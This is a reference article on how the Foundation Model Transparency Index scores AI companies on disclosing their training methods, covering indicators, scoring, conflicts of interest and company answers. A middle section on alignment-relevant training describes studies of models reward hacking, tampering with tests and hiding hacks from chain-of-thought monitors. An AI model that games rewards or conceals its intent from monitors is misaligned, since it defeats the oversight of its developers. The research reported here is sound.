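# How the Foundation Model Transparency Index and similar scorecards rate AI companies on disclosing their training methods

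## What is the index, and why does it matter what companies say about training?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is a scorecard that rates AI companies on how much they publish about their main model. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that are trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Each company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, that it meets. Some indicators are simple, such as whether the company discloses how much data it trained on. Others cover contracts and working conditions, such as whether it discloses what it pays for licensed text and where its data workers live.

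Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads the project. CRFM grew out of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which describes the center's purpose as shaping how companies develop and deploy these models through norms, industry standards and public policy. Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral candidate, and Percy Liang, CRFM's director, assembled the first team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Berkeley joined for the 2025 edition. An outside board, whose members include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on design and presentation, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a role in October 2025 at Google, which the index rates.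 *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

The index has had three editions, which covered ten companies in October 2023, fourteen in May 2024 and thirteen in December 2025. The index team scores each company on one flagship model, chosen for the resources behind it, its capabilities and its effect on society. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google, all of which now have successors. Either the company or the index team writes a transparency report that addresses each of the 100 indicators in turn. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, when the team also rewrote most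 of the indicators.

The indicators fall into three domains, each divided into subdomains. The upstream domain (34 indicators in 2025) covers what goes into building a model: data, computing power, training methods, money and staff. The model domain (30) covers the finished product, including its size and architecture, its capabilities and risks, the safeguards the developer added and how it was released. The downstream domain (36) covers what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how the company handles incidents. Wan and colleagues gave twelve of the upstream indicators to data acquisition, nine to compute (the processing that training requires, along with its energy and water) and three to training methods.

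Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) introduced the index in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They borrowed its format from social science, where a composite index combines many measurable items into one figure. The United Nations ranks countries this way in its Human Development Index. The team was worried by what had happened in social media, where companies disclosed little about how they moderated posts or shared user data, and harms such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal followed. Foundation models seemed to be going the same way. In its technical report for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method. The index team hoped that a public ranking would push companies to disclose more, and that the gaps it exposed would help lawmakers decide what to require.

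The score measures only disclosure. A company that admits it does not pay its data workers a living wage still earns the point for disclosing it. Bommasani defended this approach to Stanford HAI as a first step, saying that without transparency, regulators "can't even pose the right questions". But a company can score high despite careless training, and a low scorer may be doing everything well in private.

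### How a developer builds a model

Training methods differ between companies, and outsiders rarely know one in full, but the general order of steps is familiar. Developers first gather data by taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, licensing archives, reusing what customers type into their products and paying people to write new material. They also generate synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Then they filter all of this data to remove duplicates, junk and sometimes dangerous content.

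The next step is pretraining. A training stage is any identifiable step that substantially changes the model, and each stage has a training objective, the quantity it optimises. In pretraining the objective is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the collected text. The model assigns a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to each token xₜ given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of information and can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse requests or tell the truth, because its training text contains all sorts of speakers.

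Everything after that is post-training, which shapes most of the model's conduct. Developers now also rely on it for capabilities. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of the International AI Safety Report by a large group of scientists, notes that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts and the responses it wants, then trains the model to imitate those responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on different data. A few thousand good examples can turn a base model into something that behaves like an assistant.

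Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model now learns from its own attempts. It produces a response, something assigns the response a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. That score is the reward signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring. A developer can also replace most of the human raters with an AI model that grades answers against written principles. Either way, a common form of the objective is to maximise

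E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage, and KL measures how far the two have drifted apart. The factor β sets the price of drifting. With no such price the model can wander into strange text that happens to fool the reward model.

Newer models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Because no person has to rate the answers, a developer can run a very large number of attempts. Models trained this way typically write out long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text, called the chain of thought, as helpful for solving hard problems and useful to safety researchers,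 who can read how the model reached its answer. In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages, so the order above is simplified.

### Training choices that bear on alignment

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims match those its developers intend. An alignment-relevant training choice is one that plausibly affects a model's aims or honesty, or how well people can detect its misbehaviour. The index also has an indicator for how much water cooled the data centre, which is reasonable to ask about but doesn't affect whether the model will lie.

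One such choice is which behaviour the reward signal favours. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard illustration, which comes from a simple video game. The designers rewarded an AI player for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The player learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Nobody could have told the difference during training, because both behaviours earned the same reward.

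Training can affect honesty in a similar way. If raters cannot check a technical answer, they may prefer the one that sounds confident, and the model is then rewarded for sounding right. If a coding task rewards a model whenever the tests pass, the model can learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model collects the reward without doing the task as intended.

In an Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with open models and tools, found that models consistently learned to cheat, but then misbehaved severely in some tests and little in others. It also found that with the drift penalty in the formula above switched on, models still learned to cheat but wrote reasoning in which they appeared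 to be solving the problem properly. A seemingly routine engineering setting therefore changed how much a reader could learn from a model's reasoning.

Details about how a model was trained help an outsider judge whether it might deceive its developers. Test answers alone can't settle this, because an honest model and one that has learned to look honest when graded can give identical answers. An outsider who knows which behaviour earned reward, and which loopholes the developer found and closed, at least knows what sort of failure to look for.

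The other example is whether the developer trained the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to look acceptable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this reasoning offers a way to catch an intent to misbehave, though an imperfect and fragile one. The fear is that if training penalises incriminating reasoning, the model will stop writing down its intent but still misbehave.

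Google has measured this on a small scale. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. The comparison suggests that grading the reasoning caused the change, though one small run cannot establish how large the effect is in a commercial model.

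Developers can also do this by accident. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Redwood concludes that these models' reasoning deserves less trust, although one of its researchers guesses that other features of Anthropic's training matter more than the accident. Outsiders can debate this only because Anthropic published the error.

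If a company said only "we do not train on the reasoning," readers still wouldn't know whether other parts of training had affected it. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about training models out of covert misbehaviour, the speaker describes rewarding only outcomes during reinforcement learning, but concedes that the earlier supervised stage put some pressure on the reasoning. Decisions made before that stage also matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase its control over what the written reasoning looks like. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor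 through their written reasoning.

The question was already public by then. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's newest model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report this.

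When companies publish such facts, they tend to put them in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its properties, tests and safeguards. These documents can be long and candid but still cover testing in more detail than training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a detailed alignment assessment, and Anthropic described the card as mainly concerned with safety-related testing. Readers have to look elsewhere to learn what made the models behave as they did in those tests.

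### Transparency and openness

The index team distinguishes openness from transparency, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) defines openness as a property of a model, meaning that its weights are publicly available, and transparency as a property of a company, which depends on how much it tells the public about its practices. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its developer may have said almost nothing about how it was built.

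Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla does mention a fuller release, from a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code together.

The distinction matters in practice for the two training choices above. Outsiders who have a model's weights can run their own tests and even continue the training, which made it possible to replicate Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment. But they can't read from the weights what the developer rewarded or whether a grader ever saw the chain of thought. A company could publish both facts while keeping its weights closed.

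EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own open models, objected that the first edition of the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, rather than transparency in this sense. Whether the objection holds depends partly on what the points are for, and how many of them a company can earn without saying anything about how it shaped its model's behaviour. Companies also join and leave the list between editions, so a fair comparison of scores since 2023 needs a constant panel, the same set of companies throughout. If disclosure did change, it is still unclear whether the ranking caused the change or the companies would have published the same things anyway.

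## How does a company's disclosure become a score?

In every edition of the index, the team first writes the indicators, then picks the companies, and then gathers what each one has disclosed about its flagship model. Two people score each company separately and settle their differences, and the company gets a chance to respond before the team publishes. Of these steps, gathering information has changed the most.

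In 2025, Wan and colleagues drafted the indicators from January to March, contacted companies in late April and published the scores in December. They finalized the choice of flagship models in May, so some were no longer their makers' newest when the scores came out.

### Indicators, companies and models

For the 2023 edition, Bommasani and colleagues drew the indicators from the research literature and public debate about AI, and consulted outside researchers before settling on 100. Each indicator in the 2025 set has a name, a one-sentence question, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer that would pass. Companies first received these sample answers in 2025, and IBM copied their format in almost all of its own. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. The samples make companies' answers easier to compare, but they also show a company how much it has to write to pass.

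The team scores only some of the companies that build foundation models. Britain's competition regulator had counted 160 such models from more than 50 organisations by September 2023, and the team picked ten companies for their influence and variety. For later editions it invited companies to take part. Fourteen of 19 agreed in 2024, but only seven of 23 did in 2025. The team added six more because of their importance, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, so a company may get a score without agreeing to take part. The team did not score Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, which were among those that declined, although Microsoft had taken part in 2024. One company told the team that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy.

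In 2023 the team decided which model was each company's flagship. Since 2024 companies have chosen it themselves within the team's guidance, and in 2025 they did so in consultation with the team. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a company might pick its most transparent model to raise its score, and that outsiders can't see enough of its operations to check. In 2024 Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small open-weight model.

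### From searching to asking

In 2023 the team used only what companies had already published about themselves, with a cut-off of 15 September. Researchers searched each company's documents for information on each indicator. This took a lot of time, and they could miss a page and had to judge whether vague passages answered the question. The process also didn't prompt companies to disclose anything new.

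The team therefore asked each company in 2024 to write its own transparency report. Companies could include facts they had never published, which became public with the report. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, and reported a total of 910,000 chip-hours.

Those figures don't match, since 1,024 chips running for 74 days come to about 1.8 million chip-hours. The chips may have been idle half the time, or someone may have made a mistake. The procedure has no step for finding out. Scorers judge whether an answer addresses the indicator, and they cannot audit a company's data centre.

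Asking companies has another drawback. In 2023 the team sometimes found facts in a company's documents that the company had not expected to earn a point. Under the 2024 rules, a company got no point for a fact unless its report stated it explicitly, even if the company considered it too obvious to write down.

The 2025 edition used both methods. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports within four weeks, with up to two more on request. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the team searched public sources, as it had in 2023, and wrote the reports itself. A Chinese-speaking team member handled material not available in English. This difference affects comparisons between scores, because a company writing its own report can add facts that a search of public sources would not find.

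### How an AI agent compared with people

For the six reports it wrote, the team also tried an AI agent, a program built on Anthropic's Claude 4 that could search the web and read PDF files. The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator, only on the company's own sites. It returned the evidence it found, a note of what was missing, and a yes-or-no score with its reasons. The team set the agent's scores aside and reviewed each piece of information by hand. Wan and colleagues state that no AI system proposed or set any published score.

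Team members then compared the agent's findings with their own. The table gives the average number of indicators per company on which one side found more than the other.

| Domain | Agent missed what people found | Agent found what people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| Model | 2.50 | 3.83 |
| Downstream | 2.67 | 8.67 |
| All indicators | 8.00 | 13.00 |

The agent came out ahead overall but did badly on upstream indicators, which include those on training. Across the six companies, it missed upstream information in 17 cases and added some in only three. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts tend to be deep in a few long documents, such as model cards, which someone has to read closely. Downstream facts are scattered over many web pages, so running many quick searches works well for finding them.

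The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but did not contain the information the indicator covered, and it often took an expert to distinguish them from passages that did. People's mistakes were mostly failures to notice relevant information.

This comparison is rough. Team members judged their own work against the agent's, and nobody knows what both missed. There was also little upstream information to find, since Midjourney and Mistral scored zero in that domain, and Alibaba alone accounts for eight of the agent's 17 misses. Claude 4's successors may read long documents better. Anthropic, which made the agent's model, was also one of the six companies. The agent missed information on nine indicators for Anthropic and added some on 13, close to its average for all six, so there is no sign that using Anthropic's own model affected the search.

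### Two scorers and how often they agree

Once the reports are ready, two team members independently score every indicator for every company. In 2025, that meant 1,300 decisions, covering 100 indicators for each of 13 companies. The scorers agreed on 89.4% of them and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found that disagreements generally arose because one scorer had overlooked something or because the two had interpreted the details of an indicator differently.

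A rate of 89.4% sounds better than it is, because two scorers who never looked at the reports would still agree quite often. Suppose each awarded points at random on 41% of the indicators. Both would award the point about 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41) and both would refuse it about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), so they would agree on roughly 52% of decisions by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

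κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The team reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023 but only the raw rate for the later editions. The later values given here are this reference's own calculation. They assume that both scorers award points at the final average rate, which was 40.69% in 2025. That makes pₑ about 0.517, and

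κ = (0.894 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) ≈ 0.78

| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (reported) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 0.70 (estimated) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.78 (estimated) |

The same shortcut gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the reported value. It slightly overestimates agreement for 2025, because the scorers did their ratings before the companies had responded, when the average score was almost ten points lower. Using that lower average reduces the estimate to 0.75. By the usual convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement, so all three editions fall in that band.

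Even kappa somewhat overstates the scorers' agreement when it pools all the companies. xAI earned 14 points, and two people giving points at random at that rate would agree on 76% of xAI's indicators. The scorers also belong to the team that wrote the indicators. Their agreement shows that they understand the rules in the same way, but an outsider might apply them differently. Bommasani and colleagues raised the idea of using outside scorers in 2024, but the scorers were still team members in 2025.

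### The company's response

The team sends each company its provisional scores with a reason for each one. In 2023, companies had two weeks to object and could cite only information that was public on the cut-off date. All ten replied, and eight contested particular scores, mostly without success.

Since 2024, companies have had longer, less formal exchanges with the team about their scores. They talk by email and video call, and can clarify their disclosures or add to them. These exchanges raised scores by 9.71 points on average in 2025, compared with 1.25 for the eight companies that objected in 2023. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had not written reports, joined at this stage.

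Each company then checks its final report before the team publishes it. Since 2024, the reports have also shown where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn a point.

### What a point is worth

Because every indicator counts equally, a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. The "methods" subdomain has three in 2025, covering the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the release of code. A company could disclose none of these and still score 97. Energy use, carbon emissions and water use in training also have one indicator each, so together they count as much as methods. Someone who mainly wants to know how training shaped a model's behavior would be unlikely to choose these weights.

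Yes-or-no scoring also gives no partial credit. To earn the 2025 point for basic model properties, a company must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. A company that discloses everything except the size gets zero, the same as one that discloses nothing. In 2023 these were five separate indicators, and the same answer could have earned four points. Several companies asked in 2024 for some indicators to count as "not applicable" to their business, but yes-or-no scoring didn't allow this.

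Critics of composite indexes have long objected that such choices are subjective and that too much is lost in a single number. Bommasani and colleagues accept that index designers have to simplify when choosing, weighting and grading the indicators. They defend yes-or-no scoring because one sharp threshold leaves less to the scorer's judgement than a scale would, and because narrow questions are less likely to overlap. They address concerns about the weights by disclosing their choices, publishing every score with its justification, and analysing the results by domain and subdomain as well as in total.

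The defence of yes-or-no scoring is reasonable, and the agreement figures support it. The defence of equal weights is weaker. Readers can reweight the index themselves, but that doesn't explain why every indicator should count the same, and most people will only see the ranking.

The published results allow one check on how much the weights matter. Wan and colleagues give each company's average percentage across 15 of the larger subdomains, which counts a subdomain with four indicators as heavily as one with twelve. Ranking companies by that average would swap Google with Amazon and DeepSeek with Meta, and would put xAI just ahead of Midjourney, with which it had tied. Every other company would keep its place, so the order is fairly stable under this change. But methods is not one of the 15 subdomains, so the check can't show what would happen if training methods counted for more.

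### Points for an explained gap

A company can sometimes earn a point without supplying the information. In 2023, the team generally gave the point to a company that said it did not have the practice or feature being scored, such as a way for users to send feedback.

Such answers can raise the averages considerably. In 2024, three of the 14 developers said they used no data workers from outside their own organisation. The average score on the data labour indicators was 50% for all 14 developers, but 36% without those three.

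For 2025 the team added a rule for information a company does not have. A developer that rents its computing power, for example, may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. The developer can now earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who holds it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the obligation.

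Writer's 2025 score is probably an example of this rule. Writer earned every point for usage data, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its model. They also note that Writer reported lacking key information from the businesses that deploy its models. Writer most likely earned at least one of the points by giving this explanation.

Under this rule, companies don't lose points over facts they can't obtain, and readers learn whom to ask next. The rule is harder to defend when a contract requires the secrecy, because the company agreed to the contract and may have wanted the secrecy. A developer that licenses text under a confidentiality clause could get the same point as one that publishes the price.

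In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues still described a looser policy, under which a company earned the point by stating openly that it did not share the information. In 2025, Google explained that it withholds its computing figures to protect trade secrets, but it earned only one of the nine points for compute.

### Declared conflicts of interest

Several members of the team have worked for companies that the index rates, and each edition's paper lists these ties. In the 2025 statement, Percy Liang declares that he was a postdoc at Google in 2011–12, consulted for Microsoft until May 2023, and continues as co-founder of Together AI, which the index does not rate. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020, and Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024. Apart from Klyman, who later joined Google, the remaining authors declare no ties to the rated companies.

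The institutional ties may matter more. CRFM and HAI, which house the index, have relationships with many of the companies it rates, including partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM came first in 2025, 23 points ahead of Writer. In 2024 the BigCode project and its partners Hugging Face and ServiceNow got the top score, and Longpre declared that he had worked on BigCode-affiliated projects the year before.

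Wan and colleagues state that the industry affiliations did not affect the scoring or the results. The scores show no clear sign of favouritism, since Google is also a partner and scored only 41. Anyone who doubts IBM's 95 can check each point in its report against the published criteria, which is better protection against bias than the team's assurance.

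## What must a company disclose about training to earn points?

Companies earn most upstream points by supplying names and numbers. The index team's notes and sample answers set how exact these must be, and they appear in each company's transparency report beside its answers and scores. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers Claude 4, which earned three of the 34 upstream points in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* covers IBM's Granite models, which earned all 34. Comparing the two is a good way to see how much detail the team requires.

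### Training data

The twelve data acquisition indicators cover the usual ways of getting data, from public datasets and web crawling to paid human work and text generated by other models. A company must first list the methods it uses. Google earned no point for answering that it acquires data for Gemini 2.5 using "most of these industry methods", according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Most of the other indicators cover the five largest sources of each kind of data. For example, a company that licenses data must name the sources and describe how it pays them.

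The requirements for human data workers are the most detailed. The company must disclose the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and their labour protections. In the sample answer, an in-house team in the United States earns $20 an hour, while a contractor pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month and has protections for those who handle toxic content.

Two of the twelve indicators relate fairly directly to how a model will behave. One covers the instructions a company gives to the people who write or compare answers. A reward model learns from their choices, so these instructions partly determine what it rewards. Anthropic had published such instructions in earlier research, but the scorers gave it no point because they couldn't tell whether the company still used them.

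The other covers the purpose of synthetic data. The sample answer describes one model that writes examples for instruction tuning and another that writes candidate responses for people to choose between. IBM answered that it generated data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to teach reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness, among other things.

IBM earned five of its twelve points by answering that it doesn't use certain kinds of data. It got two points for saying it doesn't train on customer prompts and three for saying it acquired no new human-generated data. Yet IBM also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a training stage, and it doesn't explain in its answers where that feedback came from. The feedback could have come from existing datasets, licensed data or ratings written by a model, and each source would have affected what Granite learned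 to favour differently.

Three indicators cover data processing. The company must list every method that changes the content of its data, give the purpose of each, and explain how it carries them out. The sample answer on methods has six steps: stripping out web-page code, removing duplicates, keeping only English text, removing child sexual abuse imagery, removing material that overlaps with the tests, and splitting the text into tokens.

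Anthropic disclosed that it used several cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". The scorers refused the point because the word "including" left unclear whether the list was complete. DeepSeek's answer, also fairly general, described filters for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, along with checks for bias. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* awards points for both methods and purpose on the ground that the general approach was clear. DeepSeek was more specific about what it removes, but it is hard to see why its list should count as complete when Anthropic's did not.

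The five data properties indicators require companies to give the size of the training data to one significant figure for each type of data, and to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the text. Companies must also break the data down by subject area, name an outside party with direct access to it, and list where others can obtain the parts that are available. The sample answer on size is 3 trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio. IBM reported 12 trillion tokens and estimated that 80% of its documents, excluding code, were in English.

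Readers can learn almost nothing about post-training from a total of this kind. DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples that averaged 5,000 tokens each. Those examples come to 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the pretraining data. Leaving them out would not change the total when rounded to one significant figure. A company can therefore earn the point without indicating how much data it used to shape the model's behavior.

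### Compute, cost and staff

The nine compute indicators cover the processing used in the final training run, the processing used in the whole project including experiments, the duration, the hardware, its provider, energy, carbon, water, and how the company divided its computing power between teams. Companies again need to give only one significant figure. The sample answer for the final run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs), with a link to the measurement method. IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model, about a hundredth of the sample figure.

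IBM reported training Granite 3.0 on 768 Nvidia H100 chips for 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running continuously, 768 chips would use that many hours in about 45 days. Writer's 2024 figures had a similar gap, and both companies still earned their points. IBM's flagship in 2025 was Granite 3.3, a later release in the same series. IBM describes such updates as newly fine-tuned versions or ones with a revised second phase of pretraining, so the Granite 3.0 figures may leave out some of the training that shaped the newer model's behavior.

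The compute indicator closest to alignment is the split between teams, because a company could use it to disclose how much computing power goes to safety work. The sample answer allocates 60% to pretraining and 15% each to post-training and safety. IBM reported 16% for post-training and no separate share for safety, and still earned the point. DeepSeek earned it by reporting the chip-hours for each step of training. By the scorers' count, turning its base model into R1 took 147,000 of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 5%.

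The "other resources" group has two indicators, covering what the model cost and how the company organises the people who build it. The company must report costs to one significant figure, and the sample answer divides $200 million between data, staff and computing. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. For staff, a company must give an organisation chart with the number or share of people in each team. IBM reported that 26% of its model team worked under the director of model safety.

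The sample answers are only guides to format. The model team in the sample organisation chart has 63 members, but the teams listed under it add up to 71, and the sample split of computing power adds up to 95%.

### Stages, objectives and code

To earn the point for model stages, a company must disclose every stage in the development of its model, meaning every step that substantially changes it. Developers may divide up the process and name its parts as they like, but the description has to be "clear and complete". The sample answer is a bare list:

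1. unsupervised pre-training
2. supervised instruction tuning
3. reinforcement learning from human feedback
4. domain-specific fine-tuning
5. final safety alignment

The model objectives indicator covers what each of these stages does to the model. A company can earn the point by stating the intent of the stage (such as making the model less harmful), describing the mechanism (such as the loss function that training minimises), or publishing results from evaluations before and after the stage.

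These alternatives differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who wants to know what a model learned. A statement of intent records only what the developer hoped for. In the video game described earlier, where the player learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, the designers could have earned the point by truthfully writing that training was meant to teach it to seek the coin.

A description of the mechanism reveals more about what the model learned from. For a reinforcement learning stage, this might be the formula given earlier, with its reward and its penalty for drifting. But a company can publish the formula without disclosing which responses received a high reward, r(x, y). Before-and-after results show whether the stage changed the model's behaviour on the developer's tests, but not why.

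Any of the three is enough, so a company can choose whichever reveals least. The sample answer gives a mechanism for pretraining (next-token prediction) and an aim for safety alignment (reducing harmful responses), but no test results.

For code access, a company must release code that lets outsiders train and run the model. The code "does not need to match the code used internally", so it may not show how the company set up its own rewards. The sample answer is a link to a public repository and the name of a licence.

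### Why Claude 4 got no point for stages

For Claude 4, the scorers worked from a short passage in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic wrote that it had pretrained the models on large, diverse datasets to give them language abilities. To make them helpful, honest and harmless, it then used "a variety of techniques including human feedback, Constitutional AI" and the training of selected character traits. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, some of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

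The scorers gave this zero points. They accepted that the passage implied some stages, such as pretraining, but found that Anthropic had not clearly described every stage. Anthropic's older publications explain its training in more detail, but the scorers couldn't tell whether they still applied to Claude 4.

That score is correct under the team's rule. The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, as it did for data processing. The passage doesn't give the order of the steps, or specify whether human feedback and Constitutional AI were separate stages or two sources of reward within one stage. It also omits training on tasks such as coding, which Anthropic almost certainly did, since the same system card describes changes to its training environments meant to limit reward hacking.

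The result is still odd compared with the sample answer. Anthropic names a source of its principles and discloses that it deliberately trained for certain character traits, whereas the sample's "final safety alignment" could describe almost anything. A reader would probably learn more about the model's conduct from Anthropic's text, but more about the sequence of training from the sample's list. Anthropic could presumably have earned the point by numbering its stages and confirming that there were no others.

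Anthropic also got zero for objectives. It replied that each stage has many objectives, which it does not list exhaustively, and that its system card mentions training where relevant. Its one example was that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes answered questions about children in too much detail before establishing what the user wanted, and that work with the fine-tuning team improved this in later versions. The notes allow before-and-after accounts like this, but it covers a single behaviour, and the scorers needed a description for every stage. They did acknowledge that training a general-purpose model involves many objectives, some implicit.

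### Answers that earned the points

IBM listed four stages of training and gave an objective for each. The first phase of pretraining builds general knowledge from a broad mix of medium-quality data. The second phase continues training on better data, with longer documents and more material relevant to businesses. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and hold a conversation. The last stage, which IBM calls "Reinforcement Learning-based Alignment", brings the model's behaviour closer to human preferences, to favour "helpful, safe, and high-quality responses".

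IBM's answer is clear and easy to compare with other companies'. For the last stage, IBM also names two of its techniques, proximal policy optimisation (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and best-of-N sampling (the model produces several answers and a scoring method picks the best). But IBM does not describe what the scoring favoured beyond the general terms just quoted.

IBM also notes in its change log that Granite 3.2 added chain-of-thought reasoning that users can switch on and off, and that version 3.3 improved mathematical reasoning. None of the four objectives mentions reasoning. Only IBM's answers on other indicators, such as the purpose of its synthetic data, confirm that post-training targeted reasoning.

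DeepSeek did not write a report, so the team pieced together its training stages from the company's papers on two models, V3 and R1. DeepSeek pretrained a base model and extended the length of text it could handle. To make R1, it fine-tuned this base model on a few thousand worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The resulting model generated many examples, and DeepSeek kept the good ones. It then fine-tuned the original base model on those examples and others on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on prompts of all kinds.

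This earned the points for both stages and objectives, and is much more informative than IBM's list. An outsider can work out, for instance, that habits from the first round of reinforcement learning could reach the final R1 only through the examples the intermediate model generated. The papers could count for R1 because DeepSeek states which base model it used, whereas Anthropic had not said that its older descriptions applied to Claude 4.

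The R1 paper also discloses that in the last round, DeepSeek checked both the model's reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. This suggests that the reward depended partly on the chain of thought, which is one of the training choices that matter most for detecting misbehaviour. The team quotes the passage only as evidence for an indicator about which risks the company considered.

OpenAI and Meta earned no points for disclosing training stages or objectives. For stages, OpenAI pointed to its system card and a launch post about scaling up reinforcement learning by an order of magnitude, but Stanford CRFM found no substantive information in them, according to its report on o3. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists no disclosure for Llama 4's stages or objectives. Meta did link to a code repository, but it contained no training code, so releasing the model's weights earned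 the company no points on any of the three methods indicators.

### Who earned the methods points in 2025

| Company | Model stages | Model objectives | Code access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Writer | probably at least four of the five | probably at least four of the five | 0 |

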